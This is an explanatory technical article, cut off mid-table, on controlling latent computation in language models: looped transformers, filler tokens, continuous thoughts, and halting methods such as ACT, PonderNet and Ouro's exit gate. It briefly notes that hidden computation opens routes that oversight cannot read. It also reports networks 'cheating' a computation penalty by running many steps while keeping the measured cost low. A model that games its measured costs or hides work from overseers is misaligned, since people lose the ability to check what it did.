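# Controlling how much latent computation a language model spends: halting, adaptive depth and hidden effort

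## Where a model can compute without writing, and what there is to control

Latent computation is the work a language model does in its internal numerical states without writing any text. Every language model does some. In most systems, the architecture fixes the amount per word, and a model that needs more computation writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Other designs allow more latent computation, either by repeating a group of layers before each word or by passing a vector from one step to the next where a word would normally go. Press reports say OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeats layers, but the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that the company has not confirmed this.

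We can at least measure the length of a written chain of thought, but latent computation produces no text to measure. Can anyone set how much of it a model does, and can anyone confirm afterwards how much the model did?

### One forward pass

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward part, which transforms each position's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector, making it a running sum. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, call this sum the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is that layer's hidden state. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last position's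 hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This whole process is a forward pass. It yields one new token, which the model appends to the text before starting the next pass.

An ordinary transformer passes each token through every layer once, in order, and has no mechanism for repeating layers or stopping early. A 32-layer model therefore applies 32 layers to a comma and the same 32 to the digit that completes a long multiplication. (The arithmetic inside attention grows with the length of the text, but the number of layers does not.) *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) objects that most tokens in a written chain of reasoning serve only fluency and a few demand real planning, yet all of them get nearly the same computing budget.

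A fixed number of layers also limits what a model can compute in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that, under standard conjectures of complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can determine, for networks of every size, whether a path joins two points. But the size of network a transformer can handle grows quickly with depth, because the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They calculate that 32 layers suffice for networks of up to 128 points, and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion.

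A model can get past the ceiling on sequential computation in a single pass by writing. Each token it outputs is fed back in at the bottom of the stack, so the next pass can build on the result of the last. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in a standard transformer this is the only way information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. A long sequential calculation therefore has to pass through text, which people can read. Hidden computation matters for oversight because it opens routes that don't pass through text.

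### Three places to add hidden work

The most direct way to add latent computation is to send a token through the same layers again before the model emits anything. A model that does this is called a looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer, and each pass through the repeated layers is a loop. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026. It runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications, so the 23rd application reuses the weights of layer 1. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 applications. Older recurrent neural networks also reused their weights, but from one word to the next. A looped transformer repeats its layers at a single position, and attention still carries information between positions.

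A model can also do hidden work in extra sequence steps between the question and the answer. In Coconut, a method from Hao and colleagues, the model uses the last layer's hidden state directly as the next input instead of choosing a word. This vector, which they call a continuous thought, can carry more information than a written token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, a token can carry at most about 16 bits from one pass to the next, while a vector of a thousand numbers has room for thousands of bits, though a person can't look up what it means.

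A model can also compute at positions that carry no words. If someone puts a row of dots between the question and the slot for the answer, the model computes hidden states above each dot, and the answer position can draw on those states through attention. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with such filler than when they answered at once, but larger models do use it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations to solve without written reasoning, and adding filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. Dots placed before the question gave no improvement on any of their tasks, as one would expect when each position can draw only on what precedes it.

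*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that padding the input with filler tokens such as dots widens the computation, since more positions work in parallel, while looping the layers deepens it. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise shows that wordless "pause" tokens do not help with problems that need more steps in sequence. Both results are theorems about idealised networks, but measurements by Brauer and colleagues fit them. When they decoded the hidden states above the dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as in a single pass without filler, but spread over more positions. The pattern looked much less like a written derivation, where each value appears just before the model writes it down.

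### What a loop costs

Many looped models keep some layers outside the loop. A prelude of ordinary layers turns the tokens into hidden states, a shared core runs T times, and a coda of ordinary layers turns the result into a prediction. The cost of one token is then

C = C_prelude + T·C_core + C_coda

Huginn, the model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has two layers in its prelude, four in its core and two in its coda. If running one layer counts as one unit of compute, a single loop gives C = 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. Four loops take 20 units, eight take 36 and 32 take 132, although the model stores only eight layers of weights. Going from four loops to eight multiplies the compute by 1.8 rather than 2 because the prelude and coda still run only once. At high loop counts, they make up very little of the total.

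Researchers write the same relation in several notations. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) puts the arithmetic per token at about 2(N_once + r·N_rec), where N_once is the number of weights outside the loop, N_rec the number inside it and r the loop count. The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per weight. *LoopMTP* (2026) reports that three to nine loops take 2.49 to 7.05 times as much computation as a non-looped model of the same size. These figures imply that each loop after the first adds roughly three quarters of a plain pass. The remaining quarter is mostly the output layer, which runs once. For the simple case in which m of a model's N layers run a second time, *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) gives the factor (N + m)/N. Repeating eight of 32 layers therefore multiplies the computation per token by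 1.25.

The formula gives the compute for one token. The compute for a whole answer is the sum of C over every token the model generates, and T may differ from token to token, so a model that loops more and writes less can use less compute overall. The formula also leaves out memory. A transformer stores intermediate results of attention for reuse at later tokens, and each loop normally needs its own store.

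### Loops, operations, depth and time

Four numbers describe the effort of such a model, and people often quote one as though it stood for the rest.

Loop counts are hard to compare between models because a loop can contain any number of layers. Schwethelm and colleagues built models with one, two, four and eight loops, whose cores had 16, eight, four and two layers respectively. Each model ran 20 layers per token. The eight-loop model did about 7% more arithmetic than the model without loops, all of it from a small connecting layer.

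The number of arithmetic operations, usually counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations), measures how much work a computation takes but not how much of it must happen in sequence. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but most of them can happen at the same time. If the numbers are added in pairs, then the sums are added in pairs, and so on, the total is ready after ten rounds. The computation's serial depth is therefore ten, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Serial depth is roughly the time the computation would take on a machine with a processor for every operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function, so the measure doesn't depend on what counts as a layer.

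Real machines have fewer processors than that, and elapsed time depends on how many they have. On one Nvidia H100 chip, Sukthanker and Cameron found that loops that added 25 to 29% to the layer count made each token take 1.2 to 1.3 times as long, so time grew roughly in line with arithmetic. This did not hold across model sizes. An unlooped model with 4 billion parameters took only 1.4 times as long per token as a looped one with 0.8 billion, despite having five times as many parameters. Ordinarily each loop waits for the previous one, so R loops multiply the delay by R. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a design that feeds each loop the previous loop's state from the neighbouring token. One token's first loop can then run alongside the second loop of the token before it, which keeps the delay close to that of a single pass, although the hardware still does the arithmetic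 of every loop.

The three places for hidden work differ on these measures as follows.

| Addition | Arithmetic | Serial depth | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more loop | One pass through the core for every token | Grows by the core's layers | One pass through the core, or very little if loops run in parallel |
| One more continuous thought | One full forward pass | Grows by the whole stack | One full forward pass |
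| One more filler token in the prompt | One full forward pass | Almost unchanged | Very little, since the hardware processes prompt positions together |

If the model writes the filler dots itself, each one takes as long to generate as any other token. The dots still add almost no serial depth, because a token that is always the same carries no result from one forward pass to the next.

### Who sets the amount

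A model's designer first determines, through architecture and training, which amounts of latent computation are possible. Nanbeige's loop count is two, and nobody downstream can change it. Raschka reports that its developers tried more loops and found small gains, slower training and less stable optimisation. Training compute is a general reason to keep loop counts low. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that a four-loop model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary model with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

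An operator, meaning whoever runs the model, can control how much latent computation it does only if the designer made that adjustable. Huginn's developers varied the loop count at random during training, so the operator can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops when running it.

The model can also set the amount of computation itself, with a small trained unit that uses the hidden state to compute when to stop. The Universal Transformer (2018) computed a halting probability for each token at each loop, and stopped work on the token once the sum of its probabilities passed a threshold or the loop count reached a maximum. Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) uses a trained router to assign each token one, two or three passes.

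In practice, the designer, the operator and the model all affect when computation stops. One common stopping rule, which needs no trained unit, has the software compute the model's next-token probabilities after each loop and stop when they are close enough to those from the previous loop. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is the sum of P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that P makes likely. The operator sets the threshold, the model's hidden states determine when the divergence falls below it, and the designer's training determines whether those states settle at all.

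Users can add filler to the prompt or ask the model to produce it. When Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 examples and told it not to reason in words, it produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. Users have no direct control over loops. The prompt changes what goes into the loops, but it changes the number of loops only if the designer has made that number depend on the prompt.

Users also have trouble checking how much latent computation a model has done. An operator can count the passes on the machine, but a remote customer sees only the answer and how long it took. That delay is a poor measure of computation when loops can run in parallel and a model five times the size takes only 1.4 times as long.

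## Learned halting with a price on computation: Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet

Extra steps of latent computation usually help a network avoid errors, so if the network controls how many it takes, training pushes it to take as many as it can unless they are penalised. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (ACT; Graves, 2016) adds a penalty for computation to the training loss, so the network has to balance accuracy against time. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) also uses a penalty but changes how the network stops. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) places the exit gate of ByteDance's Ouro in the same family, so the faults of the two older methods matter for looped language models too.

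### Adaptive Computation Time, step by step

Graves worked with recurrent neural networks, which read an input one item at a time and carry a state, a vector of numbers, from each item to the next. Such a network normally updates its state once per item, but ACT lets it update the state several times, using the same weights each time, before moving on. Each update, or step, corresponds to one loop of a looped transformer.

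After step n, a halting gate reads the state s_n and computes a score

h_n = σ(W·s_n + b)

where W and b are learned and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The software adds up the scores as they arrive and stops at the first step N where the running total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01. Without that small allowance the network could never stop after a single step, because a sigmoid never quite reaches 1.

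The scores then do a second job, as weights. Every step before the last keeps its own score as its weight, and the last step gets what is left over, the remainder:

R = 1 − (h_1 + … + h_(N−1))

The weights add up to one. The network's output is the weighted average of the outputs at all N steps, and the state it carries to the next item is the same average of the states. Graves chose averaging over drawing the stopping step at random because random draws make the training signal noisy, and he expected the noise to build up over a long series of halting decisions. The drawback is that averaging relies on the assumption that a blend of two states means something in between them.

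Suppose the gate gives scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running total is 0.1, then 0.4, then 1.1, so it passes 0.99 at the third step and N = 3. The remainder is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which replaces the third score of 0.7. The output is the sum of 10% of the first step's output, 30% of the second's and 60% of the third's.

Graves charges the network N + R for each item, which comes to 3.6 here. This is the ponder cost, and training minimises

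prediction loss + τ · (the sum of N + R over all items)

where the time penalty τ sets how much error one step of computation is worth. The designer really wants to reduce N alone. But networks learn by gradient descent, which nudges each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss, and a whole number like N doesn't respond to a nudge. R does, and adding it to N gives training something to work on.

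### A cost that jumps

Keep the first score at 0.1 and the third at 0.7, and raise the second.

| Second score | N | R | Ponder cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 0.30 | 3.30 |
| 0.88 | 3 | 0.02 | 3.02 |
| 0.89 | 2 | 0.90 | 2.90 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.90 | 2.90 |

The cost falls gradually towards 3.01, then drops to 2.90 when the running total reaches 0.99 at the second step. After that, the second score has no effect because the remainder replaces it. The drop always equals one minus the score of the step that becomes the last, here 1 − 0.89 = 0.11. If the first score had risen to 0.69 instead, with the second still at 0.3, the third step would also have disappeared, and the cost would have dropped by 0.70.

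*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) plots the ponder cost against a single halting score, and the line has these breaks. An earlier version of Graves's paper wrongly called the cost smooth. Graves ignores the breaks during training, treating N as a constant and reducing only the remainder R. The cost is therefore differentiable only through the remainder, as *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) notes. In the example above, the slope of the cost is −1 for the first and second scores and 0 for the third.

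Banino and colleagues object that this makes the gradient biased. In a large batch of inputs, a small change to the gate's weights that raises all the scores a little also tips a few inputs over the threshold, and each of those inputs saves a step. The average cost over the batch therefore falls by more than the gradient predicts, because the gradient leaves out the sudden drops in cost from the saved steps. Unlike noise, this error doesn't shrink with more data.

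The prediction loss also gives no training signal about steps after N. Graves derives the gradient for each score before the last. This gradient compares τ with the change in loss when weight moves from the final step's output to the earlier one. If the loss falls, or rises by less than τ, training raises the earlier score and the network tends to stop sooner. If the loss rises by more than τ, training lowers the score and the network tends to run longer. When a network stops after two steps, training compares its second state with its first but doesn't test whether a fifth would have improved the prediction.

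Graves tried penalizing the expected number of steps, which is a smoother quantity. He treated each score as the probability of stopping at that step, given that the network had reached it. The networks learned to keep the expected number low while still running many steps, which he calls cheating. Suppose the first score is 0.98, just under the threshold, the next eight are zero and the tenth is 1. The expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, but the network runs all ten. The tenth state has a weight of only 2% in the average, but the networks made its values so large that it dominated the output.

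### Choosing the penalty

The time penalty sets how much extra prediction error is acceptable to save a step of computation, and there is no obvious way to choose it. Graves suggests that it could be worked out if computation and error both had known prices in money. Without those prices, he searched a grid of values between 0.0001 and 1, training 20 networks at each, and reported that behaviour was "quite sensitive" to the choice.

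A replication shows that the same value of τ can have different effects on different tasks. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained ACT networks on two of Graves's problems. In the parity task, the network must determine whether a vector contains an odd number of ones. In the addition task, it must output running totals of a list of numbers.

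| τ | Parity: average steps | Parity solved? | Addition: average steps | Addition solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | No | 1.01 | No |
| 0.01 | 1.81 | Yes | 5.08 | Yes |
| 0.005 | 2.03 | Yes | 6.74 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 2.04 | Yes | 11.91 | No |

At τ = 0.01 the network took almost three times as many steps on addition as on parity. The penalty τ sets how much another step must help to be worth taking. The number of steps that help enough depends on the problem, so a designer who wants an average of four steps has to find the right τ by trial. Graves's own networks solved addition at every penalty he tried. Fojo and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher, which suggests that the workable range of τ also depends on the rest of the training set-up.

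### What Graves's networks did with the steps

Graves tested ACT on four synthetic problems and on Wikipedia text. On the synthetic problems, he counted an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong.

| Task | Effect on errors | Steps and difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of up to 64 non-zero entries | About 40% without ACT, where guessing gives 50%; below 5% on average at τ ≤ 0.03 | Steps grew roughly in line with the number of entries at intermediate τ |
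| Chains of 1 to 10 logic gates | About 20% without ACT; almost none at τ ≤ 0.01 | Steps rose gradually from 5 gates to 10, but were surprisingly high for the shortest chains |
| Adding numbers of up to 5 digits | No errors at any τ tried | Steps grew roughly in line with the number of digits; the most efficient networks took about one more per digit |
| Sorting 2 to 15 numbers | About 12% without ACT; about 6% at the best τ | Steps spiked near the end of the list, more so for longer lists |

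The number of steps matched difficulty best in the addition networks, since long addition needs about one operation per digit. On other tasks, the match held only for some values of the time penalty τ. On parity, networks with too high a τ took about the same number of steps for every vector, and their errors rose steeply as the vectors got harder. In some networks with a very low τ, the number of steps rose sharply after about 32 entries, which Graves took as a sign of an inefficient algorithm. A few logic networks spent more than ten steps on a single gate. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how hard a problem is, unless one already knows that the network has learned an efficient method. ACT improved results on sorting, but the best networks did about nine times as much computation as those without it.

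On Wikipedia text, where the network had to predict the next character, ACT barely changed the error. But the network took more steps at the spaces between words, and still more at commas and full stops, where Graves thinks it was preparing its predictions for the next stretch of text. It took no extra steps on strings of random identification numbers, where its predictions were very uncertain but more computation could not have improved them. A halting gate trained with a penalty on computation can therefore reflect whether more computation would help, which a simple measure of uncertainty does not.

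These results don't establish that the adaptive part of ACT produced the gains, because ACT lets the network both take more than one step and vary how many it takes. Fojo and colleagues separated the two effects by training networks that repeated every input a fixed number of times. On parity, networks with two repeats solved the task after 22,000 training steps, while the fastest ACT network needed 53,000. On addition, three repeats were enough, while the successful ACT network with the fewest repeats averaged 5.08. Networks with five repeats learned addition in 514,000 training steps, compared with 899,000 for ACT. On these two problems, at least, the benefit came from repetition. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) ran a similar comparison on newer models, setting the fixed count at three to match the highest average that ACT used. There, ACT either got more exact answers or reached the same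 accuracy in fewer steps.

### From recurrent networks to looped transformers

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applies ACT separately to each position in a looped transformer. Once a position halts, the model copies its state unchanged to each later step, where the positions still running can attend to it.

On bAbI, a set of 20 simple question-answering tasks about short stories, the model averaged 2.3 loops per position when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. The last average had a standard deviation of 2.2, because many positions stopped after one or two loops while a few ran much longer. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the missing last word of a passage, the model with halting averaged 8.2 loops and reached a perplexity of 142. (Perplexity measures how badly a model's probabilities fit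 the text, so lower is better.) The same model scored 202 with eight fixed loops and 239 with nine, so the extra loops alone don't explain the gain. Halting barely changed the share of words the model got right, which was 19%, compared with 18% for eight fixed loops and 17% for nine. On translation, halting made the results slightly worse.

Later researchers often built Universal Transformers without the halting. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, argues that some of the trouble with halting came from how people initialized the gate. He trained a small model on very hard Sudoku puzzles with a maximum of 18 loops. The gate's bias b usually starts at zero, so each score begins near 0.5 and every position stops after two loops. Graves had recommended starting b at 1, which raises the first scores to about 0.73, to prevent very long runs early in training. Sapunov found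 that the model tends to get stuck at a shallow depth from either starting value. Only four of his 13 runs from zero learned the task, although three of the failures also lacked the memory slots that his model needed.

He then set b to −3, which makes the first scores about 0.05 and starts the model off at full depth. All nine runs with between eight and 32 memory slots now worked and solved between 54% and 58% of puzzles. The trap fits the gradient that Graves derived, since a model that stops at two loops gets no signal about the tenth. (Figurnov and colleagues had used the same value of −3 in image networks nine years earlier, to stop later layers going unused.)

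The timing of the penalty on computation during training can matter as much as its size. Without a penalty, Sapunov's model used about 17 of its 18 loops on average, as Graves had predicted for networks trained without one. When Sapunov penalized loops from the start, one run collapsed to 3.7 loops and solved 3.8% of the puzzles. When he phased in the same penalty over the first 20,000 training steps, the model settled at 11.4 loops and still solved 57%. ACT also made the results more consistent in these experiments. Three models with 18 fixed loops solved between 45% and 63% of the puzzles, while three with ACT and no penalty solved between 56.5% and 57.7%.

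### Halting as a probability

ACT blends the outputs of all the steps, which Graves's networks could exploit by making a step with a tiny weight dominate the result. This doesn't work if the answer comes from only one step. A network that stops after the first step 98% of the time then has to produce the right answer at that step.

Figurnov and colleagues built such a method in 2017. They treat the stopping step as a random variable and penalize its average directly, and they regard ACT as a rough approximation to this model. On image classification, their method matched ACT's balance of speed and accuracy. They also tried a simple stopping rule that halts at the first score above 0.5 and uses only that step's output. Their own networks worked nearly as well under this rule, but networks trained with ACT lost at least 5% in accuracy because ACT had trained them to be right on average across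 steps rather than at any single step.

PonderNet uses the same probabilities. Its gate outputs λ_n, the probability of stopping at step n given that the network has not stopped before. To stop at exactly step n, the network must continue through all the earlier steps and then stop, so

p_n = λ_n · ∏(1 − λ_j), with the product running over all j < n

The three scores from the ACT example give different numbers when the network uses them this way. This assumes a maximum of four steps, with the last step getting whatever probability remains.

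| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_n | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | stops regardless |
| Chance of getting this far | 1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.189 |
| p_n | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.441 | 0.189 |

The expected number of steps is 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.27 + 3 × 0.441 + 4 × 0.189 = 2.72. It depends on every score and changes without jumps. Its slope is −1.91 for λ_1, −1.17 for λ_2 and −0.63 for λ_3, so raising an earlier score reduces the expected number of steps more. ACT's slopes of −1, −1 and 0 for the same scores don't reflect this difference.

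### PonderNet's loss and its prior

PonderNet trains on

L = Σ p_n · loss(y, ŷ_n) + β · KL(p ‖ p_G)

where y is the right answer, ŷ_n is the network's answer at step n, and p_G is a target distribution over stopping steps. The first term is the expected loss. The network answers at every step, training scores each answer separately, and the scores count in proportion to the chance of stopping there. ACT averages the answers first and scores the average. Suppose the right answer is 1, the network gives 0 at the first step and 2 at the second, and each step has a weight of one half. ACT's average is exactly 1 and its loss is zero. Under PonderNet both answers are off by one, and the expected squared error is 1.

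The second term pulls the stopping probabilities towards the target, called the prior, and β sets how hard it pulls. PonderNet uses a geometric distribution, the one that results when the chance of stopping is the same λ_p at every step:

p_G(n) = λ_p · (1 − λ_p)^(n−1)

The geometric prior has a mean of m = 1/λ_p steps. This follows from m = 1 + (1 − λ_p)·m, because the network always takes one step and then starts the same process again with probability 1 − λ_p. Setting λ_p to 0.2 therefore sets a target of five steps on average. A cap on the number of steps lowers the mean. With λ_p = 0.25 and at most eight steps, rescaling the probabilities to add up to one gives a mean of about 3.1 instead of 4.

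Banino and colleagues say that they don't penalise the number of steps and that the prior encourages exploration instead. The algebra is less clear-cut. Written out with the geometric formula, the KL term becomes

KL(p ‖ p_G) = c · (expected steps − 1) − H(p) + a constant, where c = −ln(1 − λ_p)

and H(p) is the entropy of p, a measure of how widely the stopping probabilities are spread. The first part is a plain price per step, and the second is a reward for keeping several stopping points in play. Figurnov and colleagues had used the price without the reward. With λ_p = 0.2, c is 0.22, and at PonderNet's usual β of 0.01 the network pays about 0.002 per step, which is well within the range of penalties that Graves searched.

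The prior only weakly influences the number of steps. For the four-step example above, with λ_p = 0.4, the divergence from the prior is about 0.40, so after multiplication by β it adds only 0.004 to the loss.

After each step, a trained PonderNet stops at random with probability λ_n and, if it stops, gives the answer from that step. The same input can therefore take a different number of steps on different runs, whereas an ACT network always takes the same number. In the example, one run in ten would stop after a single step and almost one in five would go to the cap.

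Scoring each step separately makes the method harder to use in several parts of one network. If each part can stop at any step, the expected loss has to cover every combination of stopping points, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. Banino and colleagues suggest choosing one number of steps for the whole input instead of one per item as ACT does. Figurnov and colleagues wanted a separate stopping point for every region of an image, so they sampled combinations during training.

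### How well PonderNet worked

PonderNet's clearest success was on a harder version of the parity task. Banino and colleagues trained the networks on 96-entry vectors with 1 to 48 non-zero entries and tested them on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT did no better than guessing. PonderNet took about five steps on these harder vectors, compared with roughly three in the ordinary version of the task.

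On bAbI, PonderNet ran inside the transformer that Dehghani and colleagues had used. Both versions solved all 20 tasks, with an average error of 0.15% for PonderNet and 0.29% for ACT. The difference means little, because PonderNet's own runs varied by 0.9 points. The ACT error also came from the earlier paper, not from a new run alongside PonderNet. The difference in computation was larger, as PonderNet took 1,658 steps, about a sixth of ACT's 10,161. A third test required the network to link two images through a third that it had seen paired with each. PonderNet got 97.9% right and the Universal Transformer 85.6%.

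Banino and colleagues also compared how sensitive the two methods are to their settings. They tried 20 values of τ for ACT, including zero, and ten of λ_p for PonderNet, with ten networks at each value. ACT solved parity for only a few values of τ, and the results at those values varied widely between networks. PonderNet failed only at λ_p = 0.9, where the prior average is barely more than one step. At λ_p = 0.1, where the prior average is ten steps, it settled at about three. Unlike τ, λ_p also translates directly into an average number of steps under the prior.

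But this comparison makes PonderNet look better than it should, because τ and λ_p have different functions. The penalty τ is a weight in the loss, and PonderNet's nearest equivalent is β, which Banino and colleagues kept at 0.01 throughout. With so little weight, the prior was unlikely to do much harm. They also got a worse result from ACT than Graves did. His parity networks averaged under 5% error at every penalty of 0.03 or less.

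*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compared a version of PonderNet with a gate trained by reinforcement learning, on adding binary numbers longer than those in training. The PonderNet version was less accurate, varied more from run to run, and was sensitive to the order of the training data. It also often ended up stopping at nearly the same step every time. The expected loss probably contributes to this fixed stopping point. It gives most weight to the steps where the network is already likely to stop, so those steps improve fastest and gain still more probability, while the rest get little training. The prior should prevent this, but it can also cause it. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, found that geometric priors pushed stopping towards the earliest loops, and its developers chose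 a uniform prior instead.

In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) tested both kinds of loss in language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and at most eight loops. They first gave the models PonderNet's gate and prior but scored only a blend of all eight states, much as ACT does. The gates' probabilities implied an average of 3.6 to 3.8 loops per token. Under the standard rule, which stops once the probabilities add up to 90%, the models ran 7.6 to 7.9 loops per token.

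The gap comes from the difference between an average and a percentile. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a token that has a 33% chance of stopping after the first loop and an 18% chance of reaching the eighth. Its average is 3.7 loops, but the first seven loops account for only 82% of the probability, so a rule that stops once the cumulative probability reaches 90% runs all eight. Random stopping, as in PonderNet, would run the average number of loops, but these models had not been trained to predict from a single state. Random stopping raised their error by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, most of the 0.24 difference between the smallest model and the largest.

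Scoring every loop separately, as PonderNet does, fixed this, but only with a strong prior. Wu and colleagues set β to 0.1, ten times the value in the original PonderNet experiments, and lowered the stopping threshold from 90% to 30%. In a 370-million-parameter model, tokens then stopped after 2.8 loops on average, and the model predicted text slightly better than one of the same size that ran that many loops without a gate. The light prior that seemed adequate on parity is therefore too weak to make the gate save computation in language models.

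### A price that stays in training

Training uses τ and λ_p in the loss, but the finished network never receives them as inputs. They affect its behavior only through the learned weights, including those of the halting gate. A user's request for more thought can affect the gate only through the hidden states it takes as input.

The penalty also applies to an average over the training data, so it discourages computation in general without setting a limit for any particular question. With the same τ, one input may stop after the first step and another may run to the cap.

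The operator still sets the threshold and the maximum number of steps, and can also ignore the gate. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the published code for a puzzle-solving network of that name always ran the maximum number of steps in evaluation, even though the network had learned when to halt during training. But lowering the threshold is no substitute for training with a higher penalty on computation. When Wu and colleagues made their blend-trained models stop earlier, quality fell so fast that, once they had saved about one loop, a model without a gate did better at the same depth.

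To get a different trade-off between accuracy and computation, the designer normally has to train another network, as Graves did for each penalty on his grid. The designer could instead vary the penalty during training and give the network its current value as an input, so that the network can learn a different stopping policy for each value. A user could then change the penalty in a later request. Neither Graves nor Banino and colleagues trained their networks this way.

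## Exit gates and stopping rules in looped language models

ByteDance's Ouro keeps PonderNet's stopping probabilities but drops its penalty for each extra step. Instead, the operator controls the trade-off between accuracy and computation with a threshold that can be changed after training. Other researchers use no gate and stop a looped model once its predictions stop changing much, which also requires a threshold. Which approach performs better on the same Ouro models can depend on how researchers choose the thresholds.

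### Ouro's gate and exit rule

Ouro loops its whole stack of layers up to four times. The output matrix can turn the hidden state into a usable prediction after any loop. At each loop t, a gate made of one linear layer and a sigmoid takes the same hidden state and outputs a stopping probability λ_t. As in PonderNet, these outputs determine the probability p_t of stopping at each loop, and the fourth loop gets the remaining probability.

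PonderNet then stops at random. Ouro adds up the probabilities as they arrive and stops at the first loop m where

1 − (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2)…(1 − λ_m) ≥ q

With gate outputs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the totals after the four loops are 0.10, 0.37, 0.81 and 1. A threshold q of 0.3 stops the model after two loops, 0.5 after three and 0.9 after four. For a given q, the same input always runs for the same number of loops, and raising q never shortens the run.

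### Pretraining without a preferred depth

The gate and the language model learn together during pretraining. The loss for each token is

Σ p_t · loss_t − β · H(p)

where loss_t is the prediction error after loop t and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* explains why the first term is not enough. Later loops usually predict better, so training shifts probability towards them. The expected loss then reinforces the shift, as it can in PonderNet, until the model always runs to the last loop. The entropy term counteracts this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probabilities.

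Apart from a constant, the entropy term equals a penalty on the KL divergence between p and a uniform prior, which gives each of the four loops a probability of one quarter. Unlike PonderNet's geometric prior, a uniform prior does not penalize extra steps, so Ouro's pretraining does not penalize computation. Its developers wanted the stopping point to depend on the difficulty of the input rather than on a general preference for fewer loops.

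They tested this choice on models with 776 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens with either the uniform prior or one of nine geometric priors. The uniform prior gave the lowest training loss, and the gap grew as the geometric prior favoured early stopping more strongly. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the uniform prior, because a prior that shifts probability towards the first loops gives their worse predictions more weight in the loss. The loss would tend to be higher even if the model were just as good at full depth. Their more relevant result is that models trained with the uniform prior were more accurate at the same average number of loops, but they give no figures for it.

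### Tying the gate to measured gains

In a second stage of training, Ouro's developers froze the language model and trained only the gate. For each token, they measured how much loop t had lowered the prediction error,

gain_t = max(0, loss_(t−1) − loss_t)

and converted the gain into a target for the probability of continuing:

w_t = σ(50 · (gain_t − 0.005))

The gate learns to make 1 − λ_t match w_t. Measuring the gain requires the correct next token, which is available only during training, so at inference the gate must estimate the gain from the hidden state.

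With these constants, the target can signal strongly that the model should continue, but only weakly that it should stop. A gain of 0.1 gives w = 0.99. The gain can't fall below zero, where w = 0.44, so the target for stopping never exceeds about 0.56. If the gate outputs 0.56 at every loop, the cumulative exit probability is 0.56, 0.81 and 0.92 after one, two and three loops. An operator who sets q at 0.9 then gets three loops for a token that needed one. The threshold q is therefore not a level of confidence that the answer is right.

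The target is also based on the gain from only one loop at a time. Suppose the errors after four loops are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The third loop brought no gain, so the target favours stopping there, although the fourth loop would have cut the error by a third.

### The comparison on MMLU

Ouro's developers compared stopping rules on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The figures below are for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

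| Stopping rule | Average loops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | 1 | 41.2% |
| Fixed count | 2 | 60.4% |
| Fixed count | 3 | 66.7% |
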